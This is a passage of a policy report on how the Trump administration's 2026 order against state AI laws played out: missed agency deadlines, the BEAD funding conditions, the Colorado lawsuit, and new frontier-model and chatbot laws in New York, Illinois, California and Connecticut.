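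Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposes federal limits on state AI laws, organized the letter, according to MLex's *US state Republican lawmakers urge White House not to block AI laws* (2026). Thirteen of the signers came from Ohio and five from New Hampshire. None came from Missouri, Nebraska, Louisiana or Florida. Two Tennessee representatives and two Utah legislators signed, but Yager and the sponsors of Utah's HB 286 did not. The letter shows that discontent went well beyond Utah, though few of the signers had a bill that the White House was known to be fighting.

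Thad Claggett, the Ohio signer, continued with his AI personhood bill but planned to consult the White House. He told Axios that Congress found new technology very hard to deal with. His subject was probably fairly safe, since Tennessee enacted its own personhood exclusion that spring.

Pennsylvania State Senator Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican who did not sign the letter, told NPR in March that she was only "mildly interested" in what the federal government was doing because it took too long. Her chatbot bill later passed one chamber, according to a list of state legislation compiled by Gluck and Fryc of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

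## Which threats Washington carried out, March to December 2026

White House officials were calling state legislators in the spring of 2026, but the agencies carrying out the order fell behind schedule. The Commerce Department missed its 11 March deadline for listing onerous state laws, and no state is known to have lost money over an AI law. The Justice Department went to court against one state, Colorado, by joining a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had already filed.

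| Part of the order | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| List of onerous laws (Commerce Department) | 11 March | Missed; no list is known to have appeared since |
| Conditions on leftover BEAD money (NTIA) | 11 March | Postponed, and still undecided in the fall |
| Policy statement on truthful outputs (FTC) | 11 March | Proposed on 1 July |
| Proceeding on a national disclosure standard (FCC) | 90 days after the list | The deadline depends on the missing list |
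| Proposal for a federal law (White House advisers) | No date | Recommendations to Congress on 20 March |
| Lawsuits (Justice Department) | No date | Joined xAI's suit against Colorado on 24 April |

### The missing list

Before the deadline, S&P Global, a financial data company, described the list as a road map for the AI Litigation Task Force. The Justice Department joined xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law without the list. It had little need of the list to identify that law, which was the only state AI law the order had singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

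The delay mattered more for funding, because without a list no state could become ineligible for its leftover broadband money under section 5(a).

But the delay also left legislators uncertain. A published list would have reassured the states not on it and given the others a specific decision to challenge. Without one, a cautious committee chairman in Virginia or a rural senator in Missouri could fear that almost any AI bill put the money at risk. There is no evidence that the department withheld the list to create this uncertainty.

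### The broadband money

NTIA had planned to tell states by 11 March how they could spend $21 billion in leftover BEAD funds and which states might be ineligible. On 6 March its head, Arielle Roth, postponed the guidance. She said the agency needed more time to review comments and wanted to hear from state broadband officials again, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026).

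At a House hearing on 30 June, Roth promised spending guidance "this summer." When Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, asked about the AI condition, Roth said that broadband and AI had a "symbiotic relationship" but that the agency had made "no final decision," as Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported.

Matsui objected that Congress had not made broadband money depend on whether a state regulates AI. Roth's remark about symbiosis answers only a different complaint, that AI laws have nothing to do with broadband.

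In early September NTIA opened some of the unused money to applications, but only for connecting places that earlier rounds had missed (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). The agency said further guidance on non-deployment spending was not coming soon (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). The September decision could shrink the sum at risk under the order, because money that goes to new connections is no longer left over.

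At the end of that month, six US senators, including Republicans Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, wrote to the Commerce Department to ask for the guidance (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). In the fall, Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* (2026) still listed the use of these funds as an open question.

So states that had given up AI bills to protect the money were waiting for it alongside states that had not. Legislators in Louisiana and Virginia had shelved bills partly for this reason, and a senator from each state signed the September letter. Those two states could still benefit if NTIA eventually excludes states with AI laws, but so far shelving the bills has given them no advantage over California.

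In June, California and Illinois were the only states still waiting for approval of their plans to build connections. Trump had named both when he signed the order. When Representative Nanette Barragán, a California Democrat, asked Roth whether anyone had directed her to slow California's application, Roth said no. By the fall, NTIA had approved every state's plan, according to Stateside. The order never threatened the money for these plans, and the delay is weak evidence of punishment without some indication of why the two approvals took longer.

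### The FTC's proposal

The Federal Trade Commission published its policy statement almost four months late and only as a proposal, open to public comment until 31 July. The commission voted 2-0 to publish it (FTC, 2026). It issued the statement under Trump's order (Inside Privacy, *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement*, 2026).

The proposal applies the FTC Act's ban on deception to AI systems. A company may deceive its customers, and so break the Act, if it steers a system's answers away from their reasonable expectations about what the system is meant to do. This holds whatever the company's motive, even if it was trying to obey a state law. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reported that training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory responses could therefore be illegal.

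The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives "Colorado's recently revised Artificial Intelligence Act" as its example of such a state law. The choice was awkward because Colorado had replaced its law nearly seven weeks earlier. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the rules at the center of the proposal no longer existed.

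Under the FTC's statement, a company may also be able to avoid deceiving customers by telling them truthfully what its model aims to do, though the FTC attaches conditions to this. If disclosure is enough, a company can obey both a state's discrimination law and the FTC Act, which makes it harder to argue in court that the federal law displaces the state one.

### The framework of 20 March

In its March recommendations for a federal AI law, the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that conflict with the administration's approach. It also asked for legislation to protect children, intellectual property and free speech, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News. The recommendations changed no state's law. They mattered in the states mainly because legislators could learn from them which bills the administration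 would dislike.

Republicans used that information in different ways. Ken Yager of Tennessee trimmed his bill to suit the White House, while Florida's House Speaker, Daniel Perez, still refused even a bill that mostly protected children and consumers.

The legislature in Democratic-led Illinois sent the governor a bill on frontier models with almost unanimous support. Republicans there had voted for the kind of rule that the framework would stop states from making. Across the country, legislators of both parties kept filing AI bills, and Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that they had introduced more than the year before.

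### What Colorado's law required

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed SB 24-205 in May 2024. The law covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that make or strongly influence important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a mortgage or a college place. It required the companies that develop these systems and the businesses that use them ("deployers") to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

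Deployers had to assess their systems for this risk every year and tell people when AI played a part in such a decision. Anyone turned down was entitled to a reason and a chance to appeal. Developers had to give deployers the information needed for these assessments and report known risks of discrimination to the attorney general, who alone could enforce the law.

The order named Colorado because its AI law counted disparate impact as algorithmic discrimination. The administration thought companies would avoid disparate impact by making their models give false answers. Trump's adviser David Sacks repeated the point when the Justice Department went to court, writing that AI models should not have to "alter truthful output to comply with DEI," or diversity, equity and inclusion (Axios).

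### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser in federal court on 9 April, less than three months before the law was due to take effect. Its six claims rest on four parts of the Constitution: the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, the Due Process Clause and the Equal Protection Clause, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

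xAI's main complaint was about speech. It described the law as an attempt to put "the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems" and said it would have to give up its "disinterested pursuit of truth," as quoted in Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026). That objection fits a chatbot that answers questions about race better than software that sorts job applications, which is closer to what the law regulated. An employer that uses a model to rank applicants is making a hiring decision, and the state can regulate hiring decisions even if the software also produces words.

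### The Justice Department's equal protection argument

The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government an automatic right to join an equal protection case if the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche signed that certification on 24 April, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026). Colorado did not oppose the request and would have had little chance of defeating it.

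This route also explains why the department relied on equal protection, a ground that the order covers only with its catch-all phrase "otherwise unlawful." As the Justice Department (2026) and its complaint present it, the argument has four steps:

1. The Equal Protection Clause restricts a state's power to treat people differently because of characteristics such as race or sex.
2. SB 24-205 makes companies responsible for unequal results between groups, even unintended ones.
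3. A company can find such differences only by checking its results by group. If it finds one and fears a penalty, it will adjust the system until the groups come out more evenly. In the complaint's words, "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance." Colorado is then pushing companies to treat individuals differently because of their race or sex.
4. The law also exempts some discrimination intended to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." So the state forbids some unequal treatment and permits other unequal treatment, depending on its purpose.

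Suppose a bank's software approves 60 percent of white loan applicants and 50 percent of Black applicants, though it never uses their race. The department argues that the bank will lower its approval standard for Black applicants to protect itself. The state's law would then cause a white applicant who just misses the higher standard to lose a loan because of race.

### What Colorado could answer

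On the day of the intervention, a spokesman for Weiser told The Denver Post (2026) that the office would "do our talking in our court papers." Three days later, the court suspended the deadline for those papers. Colorado had not filed an answer by mid-November.

The state could reply in at least three ways. One is that the law demanded reasonable care, not equal results. The bank in the example could look for a factor in its software that lowers Black applicants' scores without predicting who repays, and drop it for everyone. That would narrow the gap without judging any applicant by race. In the third step of its argument, the department assumes that companies would choose the cruder remedy. Some might, because it is quicker.

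Colorado could also point to federal law. Congress has made employers liable for some hiring practices with a disparate impact, so an argument that such liability is inherently unconstitutional would also threaten the federal rule. The Supreme Court has not decided whether disparate impact rules are compatible with equal protection, though Justice Antonin Scalia warned in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that it would eventually have to.

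The exemption is harder to defend because it openly depends on diversity as a goal. But it was narrower than the department's summary implies. It covered using AI to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants, for example by advertising a job to more people. It did not give employers general permission to prefer some applicants over others once they had applied. A court might also strike down the exemption alone and leave the rest of the law in place.

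### The pause in enforcement

No judge has ruled on any of this. On 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved a joint request to put the case on hold. The order, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reproduces, sets out what has to happen next:

- Colorado finishes writing the regulations that put its AI law into effect.
- Within 28 days, xAI asks for a preliminary injunction, a court order blocking enforcement while the case continues.
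- The court rules on that request.
- Colorado may enforce the law only against violations that happen more than 14 days after the ruling.

The last condition favors companies because Colorado cannot punish them after the ruling for what they did before it, or even open an investigation. It is less clear which companies benefit. The law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes a promise not to enforce the law against xAI, but the court's order is not limited to xAI.

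Weiser gave up little by agreeing. The law was not yet in force, the regulations were unfinished, and the legislature was about to change the text. Defending the old version would have cost money and risked a damaging ruling. Still, the administration and xAI got the delay they wanted without persuading a judge that the law was unconstitutional.

### The replacement law

On 14 May, Colorado's SB 26-189 repealed the state's AI Act, SB 24-205, and replaced it with rules that take effect on 1 January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). The new law is often called the ADMT Act, after the automated decision-making technology it regulates. The attorney general scheduled a hearing on the law's regulations for 26 October (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026).

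The lawsuit was still open in mid-November, after Colorado had rewritten the law. The April order also applies to "any legislation replacing or amending SB24-205" in the same session, and it requires xAI to file an amended complaint if necessary. xAI had not yet asked for an injunction by mid-November, so the ADMT Act could take effect in January with Colorado unable to enforce it for weeks or months.

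### Did federal pressure cause the rewrite?

Trump's December 2025 order criticized a state AI law, the Justice Department joined a suit against the law in April 2026, and the state's legislature repealed it 20 days later. The timing makes it look as if federal pressure led to the repeal.

But Colorado had been trying to change the law for almost as long as it had existed. Polis expressed reservations when he signed it in 2024. In August 2025, four months before Trump's order, the legislature failed to agree on a revision and postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. A working group on the law also predated the order. Business groups had long wanted changes, and even Weiser thought the law needed improvement.

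The lawsuit came too late to have started the rewrite. On the day of the intervention, The Denver Post reported that legislators expected a reform bill within days. The parties to the April agreement also expected a replacement law, since they wrote it into the agreement before that law had passed.

The approaching start date better explains why legislators finally agreed in 2026. If they did nothing, a law that the governor, the attorney general and industry all wanted to change would take effect on 30 June. In theory the pause on enforcement relieved some of that pressure, but they passed the new law anyway.

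Colorado was also moving in the same direction as other states. The Associated Press reported that state lawmakers had retreated from broad AI bills, including those that held developers responsible for bias, after governors vetoed or resisted them. In March 2025, Virginia's governor had vetoed a bill modeled on Colorado's law.

Federal pressure could still have had a smaller effect. A lawsuit gives opponents of a law a new argument in negotiations, and a legislator who was reluctant to weaken the discrimination rules might have agreed to do so to avoid losing them in court. Loren Furman, who negotiated for the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, said in February that she hadn't seen much attention paid to the order, but that was two months before xAI sued. The best evidence of federal influence would be a change in the draft after 9 April that answered xAI's claims. Without that evidence, the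 most likely conclusion is that Colorado would have rewritten its law in 2026 even if Trump had not signed the order.

### Had the administration gone to court?

In late April the Justice Department did something very close to going to court against a state's AI law. Yet on 14 June the Associated Press wrote that the White House had given no sign of enforcing the order through such court action or by withholding money.

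The two are consistent if "going to court" means starting a lawsuit. xAI started the Colorado case, and the department joined it under a 1964 civil rights statute. The department's announcement quotes the heads of its Civil Rights and Civil Divisions but mentions neither the order nor the AI Litigation Task Force, so someone looking for the Task Force's first case could reasonably have concluded that there wasn't one.

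In substance, though, the administration had gone to court, since the department filed its own complaint and asked the judge to declare the law unconstitutional and block it. PPC Land called this the first time the federal government had directly joined a lawsuit against a state AI law. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, considered the move consistent with the policy behind the order. The Associated Press's sentence is accurate about money and about suits the government brought itself, but it leaves out the most important federal action against a state AI law up to that point.

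Jenner & Block thought the intervention might begin a wider federal campaign in the courts, but no second case is known to have followed. The Justice Department created another AI task force in November, but its purpose is to police the misuse of AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

xAI gave the department another opportunity on 27 July, when it sued Minnesota over a ban on "nudification" tools, which create realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, part of a site that tracks such lawsuits, classifies the case as a private challenge and lists xAI as the only plaintiff. In September the court refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after its passage to sue, and xAI appealed.

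The administration had promised to leave child safety to the states, and a ban on fake nude images would have been an awkward law to attack. The department would also have had no automatic right to join xAI's lawsuit in Minnesota, because the company's only claim there was about free speech.

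## California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut go ahead, December 2025 to autumn 2026

While federal agencies were missing their deadlines, four Democratic-led states kept adding AI laws. New York and Illinois adopted safety rules for frontier models that closely follow California's SB 53. Connecticut regulated chatbots and hiring software, and California added rules on chatbots and workplace AI. None of the four appears to have lost federal money or faced a federal lawsuit over these laws.

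### New York signs first and softens later

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump signed his order. eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* called the signing defiant and quoted her as saying that the law built on California's to create "a unified benchmark" while the federal government "lags behind."

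But Hochul had insisted on a weaker law than the one the legislature passed that summer. In a memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" and announced that legislators had agreed to change it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The amendments replaced the original text with one much closer to SB 53.

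The final version of the RAISE Act lowered the fines and dropped the independent audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts. It kept a requirement that companies report serious incidents within 72 hours (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, though the sponsors wanted stronger rules (*Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). Trump's order probably had little effect, because the negotiations had already lasted months when he signed it.

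The law covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. MultiState thinks this limit may help the law withstand legal challenges, and Trump complained in the order about states regulating conduct beyond their borders. But the limit excludes very little in practice, because a chatbot available nationwide also operates in New York.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will enforce the RAISE Act's reporting rules and can write more detailed ones, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

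### Three frontier laws on one pattern

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, before the order, and it took effect in January 2026. The law requires the largest developers to write and follow their own safety plans, called frontier AI frameworks. A framework describes how the company tests whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce that risk, and how it guards against theft of the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its answers).

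New York and Illinois copied this approach. All three laws also resemble Utah's HB 286, even in how they define a catastrophic risk. So in July Illinois enacted many of the rules that the White House had called "unfixable" in Utah's bill in February.

The comparison below uses California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, engrossed text).

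| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Same, for models in New York | Same as California |
| What they publish | Safety framework; risk summaries with each new model | Same | Same, plus audit results |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
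| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws use "the same core regulatory template." This similarity weakens the administration's complaint about a patchwork of state laws, at least for frontier models. A developer can publish one framework for all three states and meet every incident deadline by reporting within 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency. It must still deal with three state agencies, and New York and Illinois also require it to disclose its major owners and help pay for enforcement.

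Most of these duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, although Trump argued in his order that a patchwork of state laws is hardest on start-ups. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has to publish basic information about it and report serious incidents, but few start-ups can afford to train one.

The three states also prepared for a federal law. California and New York can let companies satisfy the incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its whole law, but only if the standard required comparable independent audits. These clauses make it easier to believe state leaders who said they were filling a gap left by Congress.

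### Illinois adds audits, with Republican votes

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 on 27 May 2026, by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to the software company Airia (2026). Democrats held 78 House seats and 40 Senate seats, so at least 32 Republican representatives and 12 Republican senators voted for it. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) labels the bill's sponsorship "Broadly Bipartisan."

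Support was more partisan in California, where SB 53 had only Democratic sponsors and won final Senate approval by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025)). That vote took place three months before the order, whereas Illinois Republicans voted for a stricter law after it.

Illinois Republicans were in an easier position than Republican leaders in Utah or Florida. Democrats could have passed the bill without them, so voting for it did the White House no harm, and voting against it would have put them on record opposing safety rules for AI companies. The reported White House lobbying also focused on Republican-controlled states. Republicans could still have voted no to show loyalty to Trump, but hardly any did. After the governor signed the bill, Illinois Senate Republicans told constituents in *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) that it would bring "accountability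 standards" to leading AI companies.

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, making Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026)). He presented Illinois as a national leader in "setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth" (JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026)).

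From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The audit checks whether a company has met the law's requirements and followed its own framework. It doesn't assess whether a model is safe, so a company could pass by following a weak framework. The audit is still useful because California and New York have no comparable routine check. Those states might learn that a company had ignored its framework only if an employee reported it or after an accident.

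The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that some duties begin a year later. In the engrossed text, one of these is the duty to publish a framework.

### Connecticut leaves out the most contested rules

Connecticut's SB 5 covers more subjects than the other three states' frontier laws but requires much less of frontier developers. Governor Ned Lamont signed the 39-section bill on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026), or on 2 June, according to Ropes & Gray's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law Covering Employment, Healthcare and Online Safety* (2026).

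The law has three main parts on AI:

- **Companion chatbots.** Operators must detect and respond to users who talk about harming themselves, and must tell users that they are talking to AI if they might think otherwise. A chatbot may interact with minors only if its operator has designed it not to encourage self-destructive behavior and gives parents tools to manage its use.
- **Hiring and employment.** Employers must tell applicants and workers when they use AI in employment decisions.
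- **Frontier models.** Developers may not retaliate against employees who report dangers.

Most of the law took effect on 1 October 2026. The companion chatbot rules follow in January 2027, and the employment rules apply to systems that employers start using from October 2027 (Holland & Knight (2026)).

Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower rule from the California and New York approach, leaving out risk assessments, incident reports and audits (Brennen, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026)). Its employment rules require only disclosure, not risk assessments, and don't address "algorithmic discrimination," the subject on which the order had criticized Colorado (Mondaq, *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026)).

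Connecticut therefore avoided the two kinds of law that the administration disliked most. That could be a response to the order, but the state had been arguing over AI regulation for several years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. Governors in other states had also resisted broad AI bills. Lamont said SB 5 "strikes a good balance" between goals that included protecting children and treating workers fairly (MLex's *Connecticut Gov. Lamont signs AI legislation with chatbot, employment provisions* (2026)). The bill passed with support from both parties (WSHU's *CT passes new AI law adding regulations on chatbots, social media* (2026)).

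The order's child safety carve-out might cover some of the chatbot rules, but not the rules on employers or whistleblowers. Connecticut was cautious about what it regulated, but it still regulated subjects outside the order's carve-outs.

### What Newsom signed and vetoed in 2026

In 2025, before Trump's order, Newsom vetoed stricter versions of some of California's new rules. He rejected AB 1064, which would have set substantial limits on chatbots, and signed the milder SB 243 (EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*). He also vetoed the first "No Robo Bosses Act," a bill on employers' use of AI. He complained that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses using harmless tools, HR Dive reported.

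Newsom was more receptive in September 2026, when he signed a law that makes chatbot operators assess the risks before releasing their products, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The law went significantly further than SB 243, which relied mainly on warnings and safeguards against self-harm and sexual content. Another measure limited chatbot sessions as part of a package to protect children online (LAist's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026)).

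On 30 September, his last day to act on bills before leaving office in January, Newsom signed a new No Robo Bosses Act. It covers only discipline and firing, while the 2025 bill also covered hiring and promotion. An employer can't rely on AI alone to make those decisions. If software does most of the evaluation, a person has to review and confirm the result, and the employee has a right to know that the employer used AI (California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026)).

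Other laws he signed that day ban workplace surveillance tools in bathrooms and require employers to disclose when AI causes mass layoffs. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) also lists a rule requiring developers of AI tools for medical decisions to take reasonable steps to reduce known or predictable bias. The rule resembles the duty of reasonable care in Colorado's original law but applies only to medicine. None of these subjects is among the order's named exceptions.

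*On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions had made a priority. The two he vetoed would have protected health care workers. Union leaders had warned that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. He visited South Carolina, an early primary state, the same month.

Newsom's ambitions also gave him a reason to pick a public fight with Trump. He signed the bills a day after Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and announced a safety agreement he called "morally binding" (Maxwell (2026), in *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*). Newsom also ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence," because Trump had told American diplomats to call it "super intelligence." Unlike the employment laws, that order had no effect on AI companies.

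### Why they thought the risk worth taking

The most common stated reason for going ahead was that Congress had not acted. When Newsom signed SB 53, his office cited the federal government's failure to pass "comprehensive, sensible AI policy" and offered the law as a national model (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025)). A year later he told reporters, "We have to do a lot more in the absence of federal leadership," and did not rule out a special session on AI. Hochul had made the same argument in New York.

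Congress's inaction is a good reason for a state to regulate, but it doesn't explain why these states were less afraid of the order than Virginia, where that inaction was just as obvious.

Doubts about the order's legal force better explain why these states went ahead. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Roll Call that the plan rested on "faulty legal theories" and would mostly fail to stop states from protecting their residents. Teri Olle, whose group co-sponsored SB 53, called the order a "harassment scheme" and expected California to fight any federal lawsuit. California's leaders had said the same since December, and a state that expects to go to court anyway has less to lose by passing another law.

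The administration's delays made Trump's threat less credible as the year went on. Hochul signed the RAISE Act before anyone knew how the agencies would carry out the order. By the time Illinois legislators voted on SB 315, the Commerce Department's list was 11 weeks overdue. The bill's sponsor, Democratic State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent" (Levy, 2026, *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*).

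Illinois still took a real risk, because its broadband construction plan was awaiting federal approval when legislators voted. Democrats in Virginia had postponed much less ambitious bills to protect their state's leftover broadband funds.

Supporters of regulation also believed voters were on their side. Olle said the politics were "very squarely on the side of common sense regulation." Roll Call cited a 2025 Gallup poll in which 80 percent of respondents wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Gallup didn't specify in the question whether states or Congress should make the rules, so people who wanted a single federal law could have agreed too. The poll result helps explain why few politicians in either party wanted to vote against SB 315.

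### Industry money as the bigger obstacle

Olle had told Roll Call that the bigger obstacle was the "hundreds of millions of dollars" that technology executives had put into political committees. She didn't name the committees or break down the total by state, so it isn't clear how much of it targeted state legislators. One known contribution is the $5 million for Byron Donalds in Florida.

Campaign money threatens a legislator more directly than the order does. If the administration withholds broadband funds, the whole state shares the loss and can challenge the decision in court. A legislator who faces a well-funded opponent may lose the next election. The industry can also spend without waiting for a federal agency to publish a list.

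New York's experience supports Olle's view. Industry pressure helped remove audits and whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act, while Trump's order did not stop Hochul from signing it. California's record is more mixed. Technology executives disliked SB 53, yet it passed so easily that Olle was surprised. In 2026, unions also had influence, and Newsom signed most of what they wanted.

Olle's comparison also fits Colorado, where business groups had pressed for a weaker law long before the White House got involved. It fits Virginia less well, because Democrats there postponed AI bills mainly to protect broadband funding.

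## What the mid-2026 counts show about party

Utah, Virginia and Illinois drew attention because their legislatures did something surprising, so they may not be typical. If party explains how states responded to Trump's order, a count of every state's laws should also show a partisan pattern.

The NYU Center on Technology Policy, directed by Brennen, counted 109 state AI laws enacted in 2026 by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states with at least one new AI law fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. About 61 percent of Republican-led states had enacted one, compared with 69 percent of Democratic-led states.

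Three Republican-led states had no regular legislative session in 2026. This is a simpler explanation for the gap than Roll Call's account, which would also predict a gap in that direction.

### Leaving out the states that didn't meet

Brennen gives percentages, not numbers of states. The only whole numbers that fit those percentages are 14 of the 23 Republican-led states and 11 of the 16 Democratic-led states. The other four of the 29 states must have had divided government.

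The legislatures of Montana, North Dakota, Texas and Nevada did not convene in 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026). The first three states are Republican-led, and Nevada has divided government. The last column of the table excludes all four. The numbers of states and the adjusted shares were calculated for this report from Brennen's percentages.

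| Party control | States | With a new AI law by 1 July | Share of all states | Share of states with a regular session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican-led | 23 | 14 | 61% | 70% (14 of 20) |
| Democratic-led | 16 | 11 | 69% | 69% (11 of 16) |
| Divided | 11 | 4 | 36% | 40% (4 of 10) |

The gap between Republican-led and Democratic-led states disappears when only those whose legislatures met are counted. States where the two parties share power lag well behind both groups, but there are only 11 of them, and some, such as Michigan and Pennsylvania, have legislatures that sit all year.

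The share of Democratic-led states with a new AI law was likely to rise after 1 July, when ten of the 21 states without one still had legislatures in session. One of the ten was California, whose September laws bring the Democratic share to at least 12 of 16, or 75 percent. The Republican share would also reach 75 percent if one more Republican-led state passed a law.

The legislative calendar also restricted some Democrats. New Mexico's regular session lasts at most 30 days in even-numbered years, and legislators can consider little besides the budget unless the governor adds a subject (Niparko, 2026, *AI Regulation in 2026*). If New Mexico is one of the five Democratic-led states without a law, excluding it raises the share of Democratic-led states with a law on 1 July to 73 percent.

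Texas's absence may also account for much of the national decline. In *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*, an article for the conservative think tank American Enterprise Institute, Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026) report that Texas considered 41 bills on the five most common AI topics in 2025 and enacted more than a quarter of them. That is at least 11 laws, and Brennen's national total fell by only 12. The two counts use different data, so the comparison is rough.

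The four absent states could also explain up to four of the ten states missing from Brennen's 2026 count. The states that did pass laws averaged 3.8 each, up from 3.1 the year before.

### Later totals

A newer count is much larger. Niparko, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, reported in late November that states had introduced 1,539 AI bills in 2026 and enacted 280. The count doesn't separate laws passed in Republican-led states from those passed in Democratic-led states, so it can't be used to update the shares above.

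It also does not mean that states passed 171 laws after 1 July, because organizations define an AI law differently. For 2025, Jamison and Palacios Figueroa count roughly 100 laws, MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) lists 136 as of November, and Brennen counts 159. One list may include a state budget that pays for AI training, while another may not.

Most laws in these totals place no requirements on AI companies. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) found that only 26 of MultiState's 136 laws directly regulated them. A legislature could therefore follow the White House on every bill the administration cared about and still add several laws to the count.

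### The broadband money

If states held back to protect their BEAD money, as the rival explanation holds, those without new AI laws should have had more to lose. Nationally, they did on 1 July, averaging $920.9 million in BEAD funding compared with $742.2 million for states with new laws, according to Brennen.

Brennen also projected what would happen once California passed an AI law. He put the new averages at $873.7 million for states with laws and $779.6 million for states without, but he appears to have swapped the labels. His own earlier averages lead to the opposite result:

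- **States with laws.** The 29 states had about $21.52 billion in total. Adding California's $1.86 billion and dividing by 30 gives $779.6 million.
- **States without laws.** The 21 states had about $19.34 billion in total. Subtracting California's share and dividing by 20 gives $873.7 million.

In the projection as printed, states with more broadband money appear more likely to have passed AI laws. With the labels corrected, states without laws still have more money on average, but California's move cuts the difference from $179 million to $94 million.

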